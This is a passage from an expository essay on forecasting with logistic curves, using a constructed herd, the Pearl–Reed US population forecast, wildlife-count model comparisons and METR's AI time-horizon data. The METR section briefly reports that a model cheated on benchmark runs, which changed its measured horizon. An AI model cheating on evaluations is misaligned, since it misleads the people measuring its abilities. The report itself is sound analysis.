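With the right r, a logistic forecast that puts the ceiling at twice the present population still beats the no-change forecast before the inflection point. A random walk with drift, which forecasts constant growth, can do better still. With 110 animals in year five and an estimated ceiling of 220, the logistic forecast for year seven is 161, while the true population is 251. The no-change forecast misses by 141 animals and the logistic by 90, but constant growth at r = 0.48 gives 287 and misses by only 36. Five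 years ahead, constant growth is the worst of the three, because by then the real ceiling has slowed the population's growth considerably.

### A good past fit and other safeguards

A close fit to past counts does little to protect against a wrong estimate of the ceiling, as the three nearly identical columns above suggest. In 1998 the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to identify the model. Sandberg and colleagues described the problem as missing data. A curve fitted to a completed S draws on observations of both the early growth and the plateau, but a forecaster lacks the later counts, which depend most on K. The fit can look equally good in both cases. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed had only an incomplete S when they estimated a ceiling for the United States population in 1920,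 as did many forecasters early in the COVID-19 epidemic.

Modis is more optimistic about incomplete curves, citing 40,000 simulated fits that he made with Alain Debecker. If the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by about 10 percent, the error in the ceiling is ±20 percent at a confidence level of 95 percent. A logistic forecast with that error would beat the no-change forecast from the halfway point, where it is more accurate even at very long horizons if it overestimates the ceiling by less than 50 percent. But the half is measured on the fitted curve, and early fits tend to place the inflection point near the present, so data that cover only a tenth of the true curve can seem to cover half. The calculation also assumes that the growth is logistic.

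The most reliable remedy is to estimate the ceiling from something other than the counts. An epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, and the number of nest sites on an island may limit a colony of birds. Such facts often give only an upper limit, but even that excludes many of the curves that fit the early data. According to a rule of thumb from an early COVID-19 study, forecasts become reliable once the total passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this rule, if at all, only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence. The study estimated its ceilings from the case numbers, and many proved far too low.

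Knowing the growth rate also helps, because a lower rate can then no longer compensate for a ceiling that is too high. With r fixed at 0.50, a ceiling of 2,000 would produce 115 animals in year five, compared with 110 for a ceiling of 1,000. An accurate census might detect that difference, but the forecaster would need to know r very precisely. In the example, using 0.49 instead of 0.50 was enough to make a ceiling of 2,000 look like one of 1,000, and estimates of r borrowed from another population will seldom be so exact.

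If neither parameter is known, the forecaster can fit a family of curves with different damping functions and see how much their ceilings differ. Modis uses only the logistic, but fits it several times with different weights on the data and chooses the fit with the highest ceiling to compensate for the bias. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He attributes this to bad luck, since the miss was within the expected error. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound on the true ceiling, unless there is reason to think that damping is already strong at small numbers.

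The interval for K should therefore be very wide, perhaps running from a little above the present population to no ceiling at all. Short-term forecasts can still be useful, because K has little effect on them. From year five, the model with a ceiling of 1,000 predicts 251 animals in year seven, and the model with a ceiling of 2,000 predicts 269. So a manager can plan for the next two years without knowing the ceiling, but cannot decide how much land the herd will eventually need.

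### A sigmoid fitted to AI progress

A 2026 dispute about the pace of AI progress raised the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models and placed its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit that this comparison is unfair, because METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, and they present a plateau as a plausible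 alternative, not a firm forecast. They don't give the plateau's height, but it has to be twice the curve's height at the inflection point. The leading models around that date had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which suggests a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects a logistic fit. It sees no sign of slowing, and it notes that fitting only the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes" from small differences in the data. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, models would reach month-long tasks around September 2028, and with accelerating growth, around November 2027. The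 curve with a ceiling almost never reached them.

Later measurements let us compare the forecasts. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Ge and colleagues had not included. Cotra (2026) calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that growth at the 2019–2025 rate would bring the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

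| Forecast for late 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid, inferred ceiling | about 3.4 hours |
| No change since January | about 5 hours |
| Constant growth | somewhat under 20 hours |

In early March, Cotra gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The exact numbers are uncertain, since few of the older test tasks were long enough for such models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But even the lowest of these figures is above both the no-change forecast and the sigmoid's ceiling.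 Constant growth came closest, although its forecast was too low. The sigmoid did worst because its ceiling was below a horizon that models had already reached. The success of constant growth is not evidence against a higher ceiling, since a curve from the min(1, 2 − 2y/L) family also grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues' second model, which multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by another for reasoning, stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off, while the measured horizons continued to grow.

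## The United States population: Pearl and Reed's forecast of 1920

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population would level off at about 197 million. The curve came within four percent of each of the next four censuses, but by 2020 the country had 331 million inhabitants and the curve gave 190 million. Whether the curve forecast better than a random walk depends on the forecast's starting year and on which random walk is used for comparison.

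### A ceiling from thirteen censuses

Pearl and Reed began with the problem of estimating the population between censuses, which were ten years apart. Statisticians needed these estimates to calculate birth and death rates, and any curve that passes close to the census counts can supply them. But Pearl and Reed also wanted a law of growth, and they warned that a close fit cannot by itself prove one. They therefore started from a hypothesis and then checked it against the counts. Shulman (1997) reprints long extracts from their paper, including this warning, in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*.

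Pearl and Reed hypothesized that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its present size and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support" in the area. The second quantity corresponds to K − N, so the product gives the logistic equation. They compared this growth to an autocatalytic chemical reaction, whose product speeds it up until the raw material runs low. They also wrote that people in a thinly settled country have many children and urge friends abroad to join them, and that both tendencies weaken as the country fills up.

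Pearl and Reed argued that population growth must end because the area is fixed. They listed six conditions for a suitable curve, which together require it to rise smoothly from zero in the distant past to a ceiling in the distant future, with a single inflection point. The logistic meets these conditions, but so do many other curves, including the Gompertz curve, in which growth per head falls linearly with the logarithm of the population instead of with the population itself. Pflaumer (2012), in *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*, fitted it to the same thirteen censuses and obtained a ceiling of 1,884 million. Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197 million therefore depends on the assumption that each additional person lowers growth per head by the same amount, not just on the limit of land.

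Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the fitted curve in millions, with t in years since 1780:

N(t) = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313t))

The growth rate r is thus about 3.1 percent a year, and the inflection point falls in 1914, only four years after the last census used. The curve matches the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 exactly, and these three determine its ceiling. Because the gap to 1/K on the reciprocal scale shrinks by the same factor over equal intervals, they must satisfy

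(1/N₁ − 1/K)² = (1/N₀ − 1/K)(1/N₂ − 1/K)

Fitting the logistic curve to the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 (3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million) gives a ceiling of 197.27 million. Using 1790, 1840 and 1890 instead gives 251 million, using 1800, 1850 and 1900 gives 186 million, and using 1810, 1860 and 1910 gives 174 million. The ceiling varies this widely even though the first curve is within 3.3 percent of all thirteen counts.

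The table compares the curve with every census, in millions. The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than one percent.

| Fitted year | Count | Curve | Forecast year | Count | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 |
| 1800 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 |
| 1810 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 |
| 1820 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 |
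| 1830 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 |
| 1840 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 |
| 1850 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 |
| 1860 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 1990 | 248.7 | 180.4 |
| 1870 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 |
| 1880 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 2010 | 308.7 | 187.9 |
| 1890 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 |
| 1900 | 76.0 | 76.9 | | | |
| 1910 | 92.0 | 92.0 | | | |

### Forecasts from 1910 and from 1950

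A forecaster who knew only the counts up to 1910 could have used the 1910 count as the forecast or extended the growth of the previous decade. The population grew by 16 million people, or 21 percent, between 1900 and 1910, and a random walk with drift can repeat either the absolute increase or the percentage growth.

| Year | Count | Logistic | No change | Constant percentage | Constant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
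| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 92.0 | 111.3 | 107.9 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 92.0 | 134.7 | 123.9 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | 92.0 | 163.0 | 139.9 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 92.0 | 197.3 | 155.9 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 92.0 | 512.3 | 235.8 |

The logistic forecast was the most accurate at every census up to 1950, with an average error of 2.3 million. The average error was 4.0 million for constant numerical growth, 24 million for constant percentage growth and 36 million for no change. The logistic was more accurate because percentage growth slowed, as Pearl and Reed expected. But percentage growth also falls when the population grows by the same number every decade, and the constant numerical growth forecast did nearly as well because a logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point. For 2000, constant numerical growth was clearly more accurate, with an error of 46 million compared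 with 97 million for the logistic.

Estimating the drift from the whole record would have given a worse forecast for 1950 than assuming no change. The population grew by an average of 30 percent a decade from 1790 to 1910, and continuing at that rate gives 263 million for 1950.

From 1950 the order is different. The population had grown by 14.5 percent, or 19 million, in the 1940s (both counts include Alaska and Hawaii).

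| Year | Count | Logistic | No change | Constant percentage | Constant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 151.3 | 173.3 | 170.5 |
| 1980 | 226.5 | 174.9 | 151.3 | 227.2 | 208.8 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 151.3 | 297.9 | 247.2 |
| 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 | 151.3 | 390.6 | 285.5 |

Constant percentage growth is now the best forecast for 2000, missing by 16 million, although its forecast from 1910 was 46 million too high for 1950. The logistic misses by 97 million and the no-change forecast by 130 million. The no-change forecast is worse than the logistic because it in effect assumes an even lower ceiling, the population at the start of the forecast.

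By 1960, whether the logistic beats a forecast of no change depends on how the forecaster uses the curve. The population in 1970 was 203 million. The original curve gives 168 million, which is below the population already counted in 1960 and therefore worse than no change. The same equation restarted from the 1960 count gives 184 million, which is better than no change. From 1970, both versions do worse than no change. The population was by then above the supposed ceiling, so the restarted logistic predicts a decline to 200 million by 2000. The no-change forecast is 203 million, and the actual population rose to 281 million.

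### Refitting the curve

By 1970 the population had passed the curve's ceiling, so any forecaster would have abandoned that ceiling. Pearl and Reed had promised to fit a new curve if the conditions of growth changed, and they had reason to do so in 1940, when the preliminary census count was 4.9 million below the curve. Pearl and colleagues could not tell whether the shortfall was a passing fluctuation or the start of a different trend, but they fitted a second logistic to all sixteen censuses, with a ceiling of 184 million.

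The new curve fit the counts more closely, with a root mean squared deviation of 0.88 million compared with 1.37 million for the old one. They declined to say which curve would forecast the 1950 census better. The old curve did better, forecasting 148.7 million compared with the new curve's 143.8 million, when the count was 151.3 million. The new curve's forecast for 2000, 174 million, is also worse. Growth had slumped during the 1930s, and a logistic can fit such a slump only by levelling off sooner.

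Curves fitted to data that include later censuses have higher ceilings. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* reports a logistic fit to the counts through 2000, and Pflaumer fitted both the logistic and the Gompertz curve to the counts through 2010. The fitting methods differ, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Last census used | Logistic ceiling (millions) | Gompertz ceiling (millions) |
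|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 197 | 1,884 |
| 1940 | 184 | 416 |
| 2000 | 443 | 1,241 |
| 2010 | 485 | 1,370 |

Even when refitted at every census, the logistic usually forecast worse than a simple growth rule. Pflaumer refitted it at each census from 1890 to 2000 and compared its forecasts with constant growth at the previous decade's percentage rate. The logistic was more accurate from 1890, 1900 and 1910, but less accurate from all nine later starting years. From 1910, the census from which Pearl and Reed made their forecast, its root mean squared error in annual growth was 0.30 percentage points, against 0.62 for constant growth. From 1950 it was 0.89, against 0.18.

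When Pflaumer averages the same errors by horizon, the logistic is less accurate than the random walk up to 60 years ahead and more accurate from 70 years on. Compound growth does eventually produce absurd forecasts, but these averages are weak evidence for using growth models at long horizons. Only forecasts made by 1940 can be checked 70 years later, so the long horizons exclude most of the starting years from which the logistic did badly.

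### What the curve left out

The largest surprise was the baby boom. Population growth rose from 7 percent in the 1930s to 14.5 percent in the 1940s and 18.5 percent in the 1950s. The statistician Udny Yule had pointed out in a 1925 address (also reprinted by Shulman) that a population whose percentage growth steadily rises cannot follow a single logistic curve. By 1960 a forecaster therefore had good reason to drop the model, whatever its ceiling. Davis (1960), in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, called the curve's future course "wholly unbelievable".

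Davis attributes the boom to more and earlier marriages. The share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married rose from 51 percent in 1940 to 70 percent in 1959. The logistic model has no variable for such a change, but models that could account for it also missed the boom. According to Pflaumer, the 1943 forecasts by the demographers Warren Thompson and Pascal Whelpton, who projected births and deaths separately, underestimated annual growth by about one percentage point. Even in August 1950, with the boom under way, the highest of three official projections underestimated births over the next decade by about 5 percent. A more detailed model would have helped only if someone had also predicted how many children people would want.

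It is less clear that Pearl and Reed left out immigration. Their equation has no separate term for it, but they expected it to decline, along with the birth rate, as the country filled up. Immigration was a large part of the growth they were fitting. *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920* reports that net migration supplied about a third of the total increase in the two decades before the First World War. Congress then restricted immigration sharply in 1921 and 1924, so some of the slowdown that the curve forecast correctly resulted from legislation. The date and severity of these laws do not follow from the logistic equation, even if the laws were a response to crowding. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) attributes the later growth beyond the curve to the United States being an open system. That can be only part of the explanation,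 because the first large error, in 1960, came mainly from births.

The third omission is technology. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015), the mathematician Joel Cohen objected that a constant ceiling ignores invention, because additional people also irrigate land and find new resources. Pearl and Reed partly addressed this problem by allowing for a series of logistic curves, in which a higher curve takes over before the population reaches the old ceiling. This makes the theory more believable as history but weakens the forecast, because the equation gives no way to predict when the next curve will begin or how high it will go.

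Adding the missing cause does not necessarily improve the forecast either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues let the ceiling on world population rise as the population grew, to represent human ingenuity. With constants estimated from past growth, their equation gave an infinite world population in November 2026. Nautilus cites a United Nations projection of 9.7 billion people for 2050.

### Simple and complex projections

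Demographers today mostly use the cohort-component method. It divides the population by age and sex and projects each group forward using separate rates of birth, death and migration. This removes several of the logistic's simplifications, so one might expect it to forecast much better.

Complex models have mostly not forecast total population more accurately than simpler ones. Smith's *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models* (1997) reviewed studies that compared population forecasts with later outcomes. Of the seven studies that compared complex models with simpler ones, six found the complex models no more accurate. Three studies tested causal models, in which variables such as employment drive population change, and none found them better than extrapolation. The largest study, by Smith and Terry Sincich in 1992, used five sets of projections for American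 states and eight methods. Almost all the differences in error were small and statistically insignificant.

The exception was a 1981 study by the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, in which United Nations projections for individual countries beat the simple rule of extending each country's growth from 1950 to 1955. Smith objects that five years is a short period for estimating growth. When Keyfitz instead extended the growth rates that the United Nations had projected for 1955 to 1960, much of the difference disappeared. This suggests that the United Nations' advantage came mainly from a better estimate of current growth.

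The United States Census Bureau's record is similar. Pflaumer cites an evaluation that compared the Bureau's forecasts from 1947 to 1994 with a simple rule, constant growth at the latest annual rate. Five years ahead, the Bureau's root mean squared error was 0.30 percentage points of annual growth, compared with 0.18 for the simple rule. At fifteen years the errors were almost equal, and at twenty the Bureau's was slightly smaller, at 0.43 against 0.46.

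These results don't show that the logistic forecasts badly in general. Smith also describes a study by Donald Leach that checked forecasts for Great Britain against censuses from 1931 to 1971 and found logistic curves more reliable than component projections, although the number of forecasts was small. Smith limits his own conclusion to horizons of five to twenty years, and he warns that exponential extrapolation does badly in places that have recently grown fast. Choosing a simple method therefore still requires some judgement.

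An even simpler curve, a parabola, forecast the United States population well. Around 1900 the physicist James Stevens fitted one to the censuses from 1790 to 1880, and it gave 287.8 million for 2000, about 6 million above the count. A parabola has no ceiling and is not based on any theory of population. In Pflaumer's tests, a refitted parabola beat the refitted logistic from every starting year. But it is one of many curves someone could have tried, its success is known only in hindsight, and Pflaumer warns against generalising from one country.

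A logistic forecast of N also doesn't give the number of children, which a school authority needs, or the number of old people, which a pension fund needs. Davis shows how much a model that includes ages can help. In 1960 he thought nobody could safely forecast births, but he expected the population over the age of ten in 1970 to be within 2 to 5 percent of 167.5 million, because nearly all of those people had already been born. The 1970 census counted about 166 million people aged ten or over.

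In one comparison that Smith reviews, the cohort-component method did forecast particular age groups more accurately. He doubts that the test was fair, because the simple rule extended one year's growth of each age group without following people as they grew older. He proposes a stronger simple method. For example, it takes the ratio of today's 30-year-olds to the 20-year-olds of ten years ago and applies it to today's 20-year-olds. This method needs only two censuses, but it still uses the one certain part of the mechanism, that people age ten years in a decade.

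### Keyfitz's question

In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) asked why thousands of articles on the causes of population change had helped forecasters so little. He reviewed the main theories of fertility and found hardly any that a forecaster could use, even among those he thought were true.

Most of this knowledge is conditional. For example, births will fall if education spreads and nothing else changes, but other things do change. Pearl and Reed likewise expected the population to stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth, and they had no way to predict whether there would be one.

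A true theory may also not specify when a change will happen. Keyfitz was confident that births in poor countries would fall after deaths had fallen, but a delay of thirty years instead of five could more than double the later population. Or the theory may link births to something even harder to predict. Births rise in prosperous times, but using this to forecast births requires forecasting the economy decades ahead. Some relationships change without warning, and others, such as the one between women's stated plans for having children and later births, help with forecasts only a few years ahead.

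Two true theories can also predict opposite changes. The economist Richard Easterlin had explained the baby boom by the small number of children born in the 1930s, who as adults met little competition for jobs and could afford large families. Keyfitz firmly believed in this effect, which implied that births would rise in the 1980s. But he also thought that women's growing wish for careers would reduce births, and he could not tell in advance which effect would be larger.

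He accepts that the logistic curve has an explanation behind it, that resources are plentiful at first and then run short, but he doubts that this explanation adds much to a forecast. The cumulative normal curve has no such explanation, yet it looks almost the same and fits historical populations about as well. A hyperbola can also fit past populations, even though it reaches infinity within a generation or two. Since all three curves can fit the past, a good fit gives little reason to prefer the one with a plausible mechanism.

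Keyfitz concludes that forecasters have to extrapolate and need not be ashamed of it. He still sees a use for causal research. A government that wants to know how a higher minimum age of marriage would affect births is asking a conditional question, which extrapolation cannot answer. He also still trusts demographers to make the best forecasts. Any extrapolation requires judgement at many points, and he thinks that reading the research improves that judgement, even if no one can identify the step at which the theory affected the forecast.

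## Counts of wild animals: 49 forecasting models against the last observation

The United States is a single population with unusually good censuses. Ecologists usually forecast from shorter and noisier records, but they have thousands of them. *Complexity is costly*, a 2014 paper by Ward, Holmes and colleagues, compared 49 forecasting models on 2,379 series of counts and similar measurements from fish, birds and mammals. For most kinds of animals, the best models only matched or slightly beat the no-change forecast.

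### What Ward and colleagues tested

The series came mainly from bird surveys in North America and Britain, salmon counts on the Pacific coast, a database of marine fish stocks, and the Living Planet Index, a worldwide collection of population records. Each had at least 25 consecutive observations. Ward and colleagues held out the last five observations, fitted every model to the rest (only 20 in the shortest series), and forecast one to five years ahead.

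The stated total is 2,379 series, but the paper's table of data sources adds up to 2,140, and the groups in its main comparison add up to 1,871. The results by group are therefore based on fewer series than the stated total.

Each series had only one forecast origin, which would make the test weak for a single population. Averaging over hundreds of series reduces much of this weakness, but it does not cancel the effects of events that hit many populations in the same years, such as a hard winter.

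For marine fish, the models forecast productivity instead of abundance. Productivity is the number of young fish that join a stock divided by the weight of its spawning adults. Ward and colleagues avoided the available series of adult weight because these were smoothed output from fishery models, and smoothing can leak later information into the fitting data.

All 49 models were statistical. They used only the past values of a series and had no terms for food, predators, or the ages of the animals. They fell into three broad classes:

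- **Autoregressive models** forecast from the latest values, changes or errors. This class includes random walks with and without drift, as well as versions that try to separate process noise from observation error.
- **Regressions on time** fit a straight line or a flexible curve to the logarithm of the counts. One flexible type is the generalised additive model (GAM), a smooth curve whose flexibility the software chooses by testing it on parts of the data.
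- **Non-parametric methods** include neural networks and random forests. They also include Simplex and S-map, which look for similar stretches in the past of a series and which ecologists often use for possibly chaotic populations.

The closest relative of the logistic in this set was the Gompertz model. Its yearly version is

expected change in log N = (1 − f)(log K − log N)

where f is the fraction of the gap to the ceiling that remains after a year. The logistic has the same form in reciprocals, so the earlier result for a wrong ceiling carries over. The Gompertz forecast beats no change only if its estimate of the ceiling is nearer to K than the present count is, now on the logarithmic scale.

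Ward and colleagues removed a trend before fitting models of this kind and added it back to the forecasts, so in their Gompertz forecasts the population returns to the trend line instead of a fixed ceiling. They also did not fit S-curves to populations in early growth. Their study is good evidence on whether a pull towards equilibrium improves short-term forecasts, but little evidence on whether a logistic curve can estimate a distant ceiling.

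### Results for birds, mammals and fish

Ward and colleagues compared each model's mean absolute scaled error with that of the no-change forecast on the same series.

| Group | Series in the main comparison | Best models against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,322 | Equal or slightly better |
| Mammals | 46 | Equal or slightly better |
| Marine fish productivity | 214 | Equal or slightly better |
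| Salmon | 289 | Better |

The best models were GAMs and simple autoregressive models. No autoregressive model stood out, so density dependence gave the Gompertz model no obvious advantage over models without it. According to the paper's abstract, the last observation was the most accurate forecast of all. Birds make up about 70 percent of the series in the table, so any overall average mostly reflects the results for birds.

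Straight-line regression and neural networks did especially badly. Ward and colleagues think this is probably because the forecasts were not tied directly to the last observation. A logistic forecast read off the fitted curve has the same problem. GAM forecasts are not tied to the last observation either, but the fitted curve can bend towards it. This flexibility can't fully explain the GAMs' success, because local regression also fits a flexible curve and was among the worst methods.

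Salmon were the exception, and the advantage came mainly from pink, sockeye and chum salmon, whose numbers rise and fall in regular cycles. Pink salmon usually breed at age two and then die, so the fish of odd years and even years form nearly separate populations. If 100,000 return in odd years and 20,000 in even years, the no-change forecast is off by 80,000 fish one year ahead and exactly right two years ahead. Ward and colleagues found that, for some salmon species, forecasts two and four years ahead were as accurate as forecasts for the next year.

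A simple autoregressive model can represent this alternation with a single coefficient, which makes each change roughly the reverse of the one before. The pattern is strong enough to be clear even in a short record. Simplex, random forests and neural networks also did well on the cyclic salmon but did worse than the no-change forecast on the less cyclic species, so their performance depended on how regular the series was.

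### Why negative autocorrelation did not help

Ward and colleagues were surprised that the simple models did not beat the no-change forecast more clearly. The series in all the groups showed negative autocorrelation, meaning that rises and falls tended to alternate. The no-change forecast ignores this tendency, so a model that expects a partial reversal after an unusually good year should do better.

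How much better depends on whether the cause is crowding or observation error. With crowding, if a fraction f of the gap to a fixed level remains after each year, the correlation between successive changes is −(1 − f)/2, or −0.25 when f = 0.5. With observation error, an overcount makes one change too large and the next too small, even if the population follows a random walk. If the variance of the counting errors is half that of the true yearly changes, the correlation is again −0.25.

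| Cause of the −0.25 | Best possible forecast for next year | Expected squared error compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards a fixed level | Halfway from the last count to that level | 25% lower |
| Counting errors on a random walk | Weighted average of recent counts | 7% lower |

These gains apply to a forecaster who knows the parameters. With 20 observations, estimating one parameter typically raises the expected squared error by about 5 percent. Estimating a trend as well adds roughly another 15 percent, because the fitted line is least certain at the end of the record.

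If the cause is counting errors, having to estimate the weights and an average yearly change is enough to cancel the gain over the no-change forecast. The Gompertz model requires estimates of a level, a speed of return to it and, in the version of Ward and colleagues, a trend. Estimating these raises its squared error by about a quarter, to roughly 94 percent of the no-change forecast's. If the population closes only a tenth of its gap to that level each year, the model can reduce squared error by at most 5 percent, and with estimated parameters it forecasts worse than the no-change forecast.

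Twenty observations are also too few to establish that the correlation exists. The standard error of an autocorrelation estimated from 20 values is about 0.22, so a true value of −0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero in any one series. The correlation becomes obvious only across hundreds of series, but each model was fitted to only one.

This agrees with Ward and colleagues' explanation that, in short series, estimating the lag terms or the size of the observation error adds more forecast error than it removes. They add that a trend over the whole record may reflect long-term dynamics that matter little for the next few years. The result is therefore weak evidence against density dependence. Crowding may well have regulated many of these populations, but too weakly or too irregularly for a forecaster to measure it from 20 counts.

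### Which species are easier to forecast

Ward and colleagues examined the GAM forecasts for 890 bird series and 133 marine fish series. Scaled errors were smaller for fish species that grow larger or live longer and for birds higher in the food chain. In their regression, doubling a fish species' maximum length was associated with an error about 18 percent smaller.

Ward and colleagues conclude that simple models can beat the no-change forecast for large, slow-growing species. The evidence is weak. The estimated effects of fish length, fish age and the birds' place in the food chain are all less than two standard errors from zero, and the researchers had selected them from a longer list. The scaled error also compares a forecast's error with past changes in the series, not with the error of the no-change forecast for the same years. Long-lived species whose numbers change smoothly may be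 easier to predict with both the simple models and the no-change forecast.

### Borrowing information from other sites

If the problem is too little data per population, one remedy is to combine data from several populations. The same bird species may live at dozens of survey sites, and its growth rate and response to crowding are probably similar at many of them. A hierarchical model estimates these parameters for all sites together and pulls each site's estimate towards the average, most strongly where the site's data are weak.

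Chevalier and Knape (2019), in *The cost of complexity in forecasts of population abundances*, fitted simple and complex models to 5,273 series for 84 species from the Swedish breeding bird survey, both separately for each site and jointly for all sites. Joint fitting considerably reduced the disadvantage of the complex models and greatly increased the share of species for which a complex model forecast better than a simple one.

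On average, however, the simple models still forecast better, and their forecasts stayed useful further ahead. The 2014 result thus held for Swedish birds even with about 60 series per species. A cold spring affects most sites in a country, so the series aren't independent, and 60 of them contain much less than 60 times the information in one. If they were independent, pooling them would nearly eliminate the estimation error in whatever the sites have in common. Even then, pooling could not correct a model that has the wrong form or predict next spring's weather.

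Chevalier and Knape still see a use for the complex models. A manager may need to know how a particular process affects a species, and joint fitting allows a model to include that process with less loss of accuracy.

### Borrowing information from other species

The population of one species also gives information about others in the same place, because they compete for food and respond to the same weather. *Beyond single-species models* (Clark, Ernest and colleagues, 2025) used 25 years of monthly trapping records for nine rodent species in the Arizona desert. The records had 319 time points, compared with about 20 yearly counts in many of the 2014 series.

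They compared four models of increasing complexity. The simplest forecast each species' abundance only from its own recent abundance, much like the Gompertz model. Two others added the effects of temperature and vegetation greenness, estimated either separately for each species or with responses partly shared among species. The most complex model also let each species' abundance affect that of every other species a month later, which required 81 coefficients, nine for each species.

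Clark and colleagues forecast up to twelve months ahead from six origins. They scored each model's full forecast distribution, including how the species varied together. The model with interactions scored best overall and from four of the six origins, and the simplest model scored worst. For example, counts of Ord's kangaroo rats and silky pocket mice tended to move in opposite directions, and the model used this to make narrower forecasts for both.

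Sharing information across species also made a more complex model workable. When the model estimated each species' response to temperature separately, it found essentially no response in five of the nine species. With shared responses, it estimated seasonal peaks and troughs for these five as well.

This is the clearest case here of a complex model forecasting animal numbers better than a simple one, but it does not overturn the 2014 result. Clark and colleagues compared their models only with each other, not with the no-change forecast. They also supplied temperature and vegetation measurements from the forecast period, which a forecaster would not have had. This gave an advantage to the three models that used the environment, but it can't explain why adding interactions improved the forecasts further, since the models with and without interactions had the same measurements. When the forecast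 started just before a drought reorganised the community, the interaction model did slightly worse than the version without interactions, presumably because the relationships among species it had learned before the drought were a poor guide to what followed.

New measurements can improve forecasts more than a more elaborate analysis of the old counts. *Microbial and small zooplankton communities predict density of baleen whales* used DNA from plankton off southern California to predict how far whale numbers would differ from their seasonal average. Its out-of-sample predictions for blue, fin and humpback whales had 11 to 52 percent less error than the seasonal average, and 20 to 65 percent less than the last observation from the same season. Because the seasonal average was itself more accurate than the last observation, part of the improvement on the last observation came from averaging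 over several years, and the rest came from the plankton.

### Penguins and vultures

Researchers who compare their own models may try harder with some than with others. An open competition reduces this problem because each entrant wants their own method to win. In the Random Walk of the Penguins contest, entrants received counts of Antarctic penguins from 1982 to 2013 and forecast the 2014 to 2017 seasons for three species, according to TBR News Media's *SBU’s Heather Lynch shows penguin populations clearer in bigger picture*. The prize money was $16,000.

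*Predicting the future is hard and other lessons* (Humphries, Che-Castaldo and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best entries ranged from extrapolations of average growth to combinations of machine-learning models. Extrapolating average growth is a random walk with drift, so one of the simplest possible rules competed with much more elaborate methods. Four entries beat an earlier model developed by penguin experts. The organisers then combined several models, and the combination was more accurate than any one of them.

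The contest's results match the 2014 finding that simple statistical models can compete with complex ones over a few years. They are weaker evidence for the no-change forecast, because average growth is a different rule and the machine-learning entries also did well. Humphries and colleagues conclude that modelling the underlying biology is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions.

Detailed models can also fail over longer periods. Conservationists often use population viability analysis, which projects births and deaths to estimate the risk of extinction. A 2009 analysis predicted that Egyptian vultures in Spain would die out, partly because of deaths at wind farms. *How Accurate Are Population Predictions* compared this forecast with later counts. The vultures had not died out, and some populations were stable or growing slightly.

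Poisoning had decreased, wind farms killed fewer birds, and the vultures raised more young than the 2009 analysis assumed. The same thing happened in the constructed example when the ceiling moved: the equation was right, but its parameters were out of date. Unlike most forecasts, a forecast of extinction can prompt people to protect the species. If it does, the forecast's failure is only weak evidence that the model described the dangers incorrectly.

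### Forecasts before the data exist

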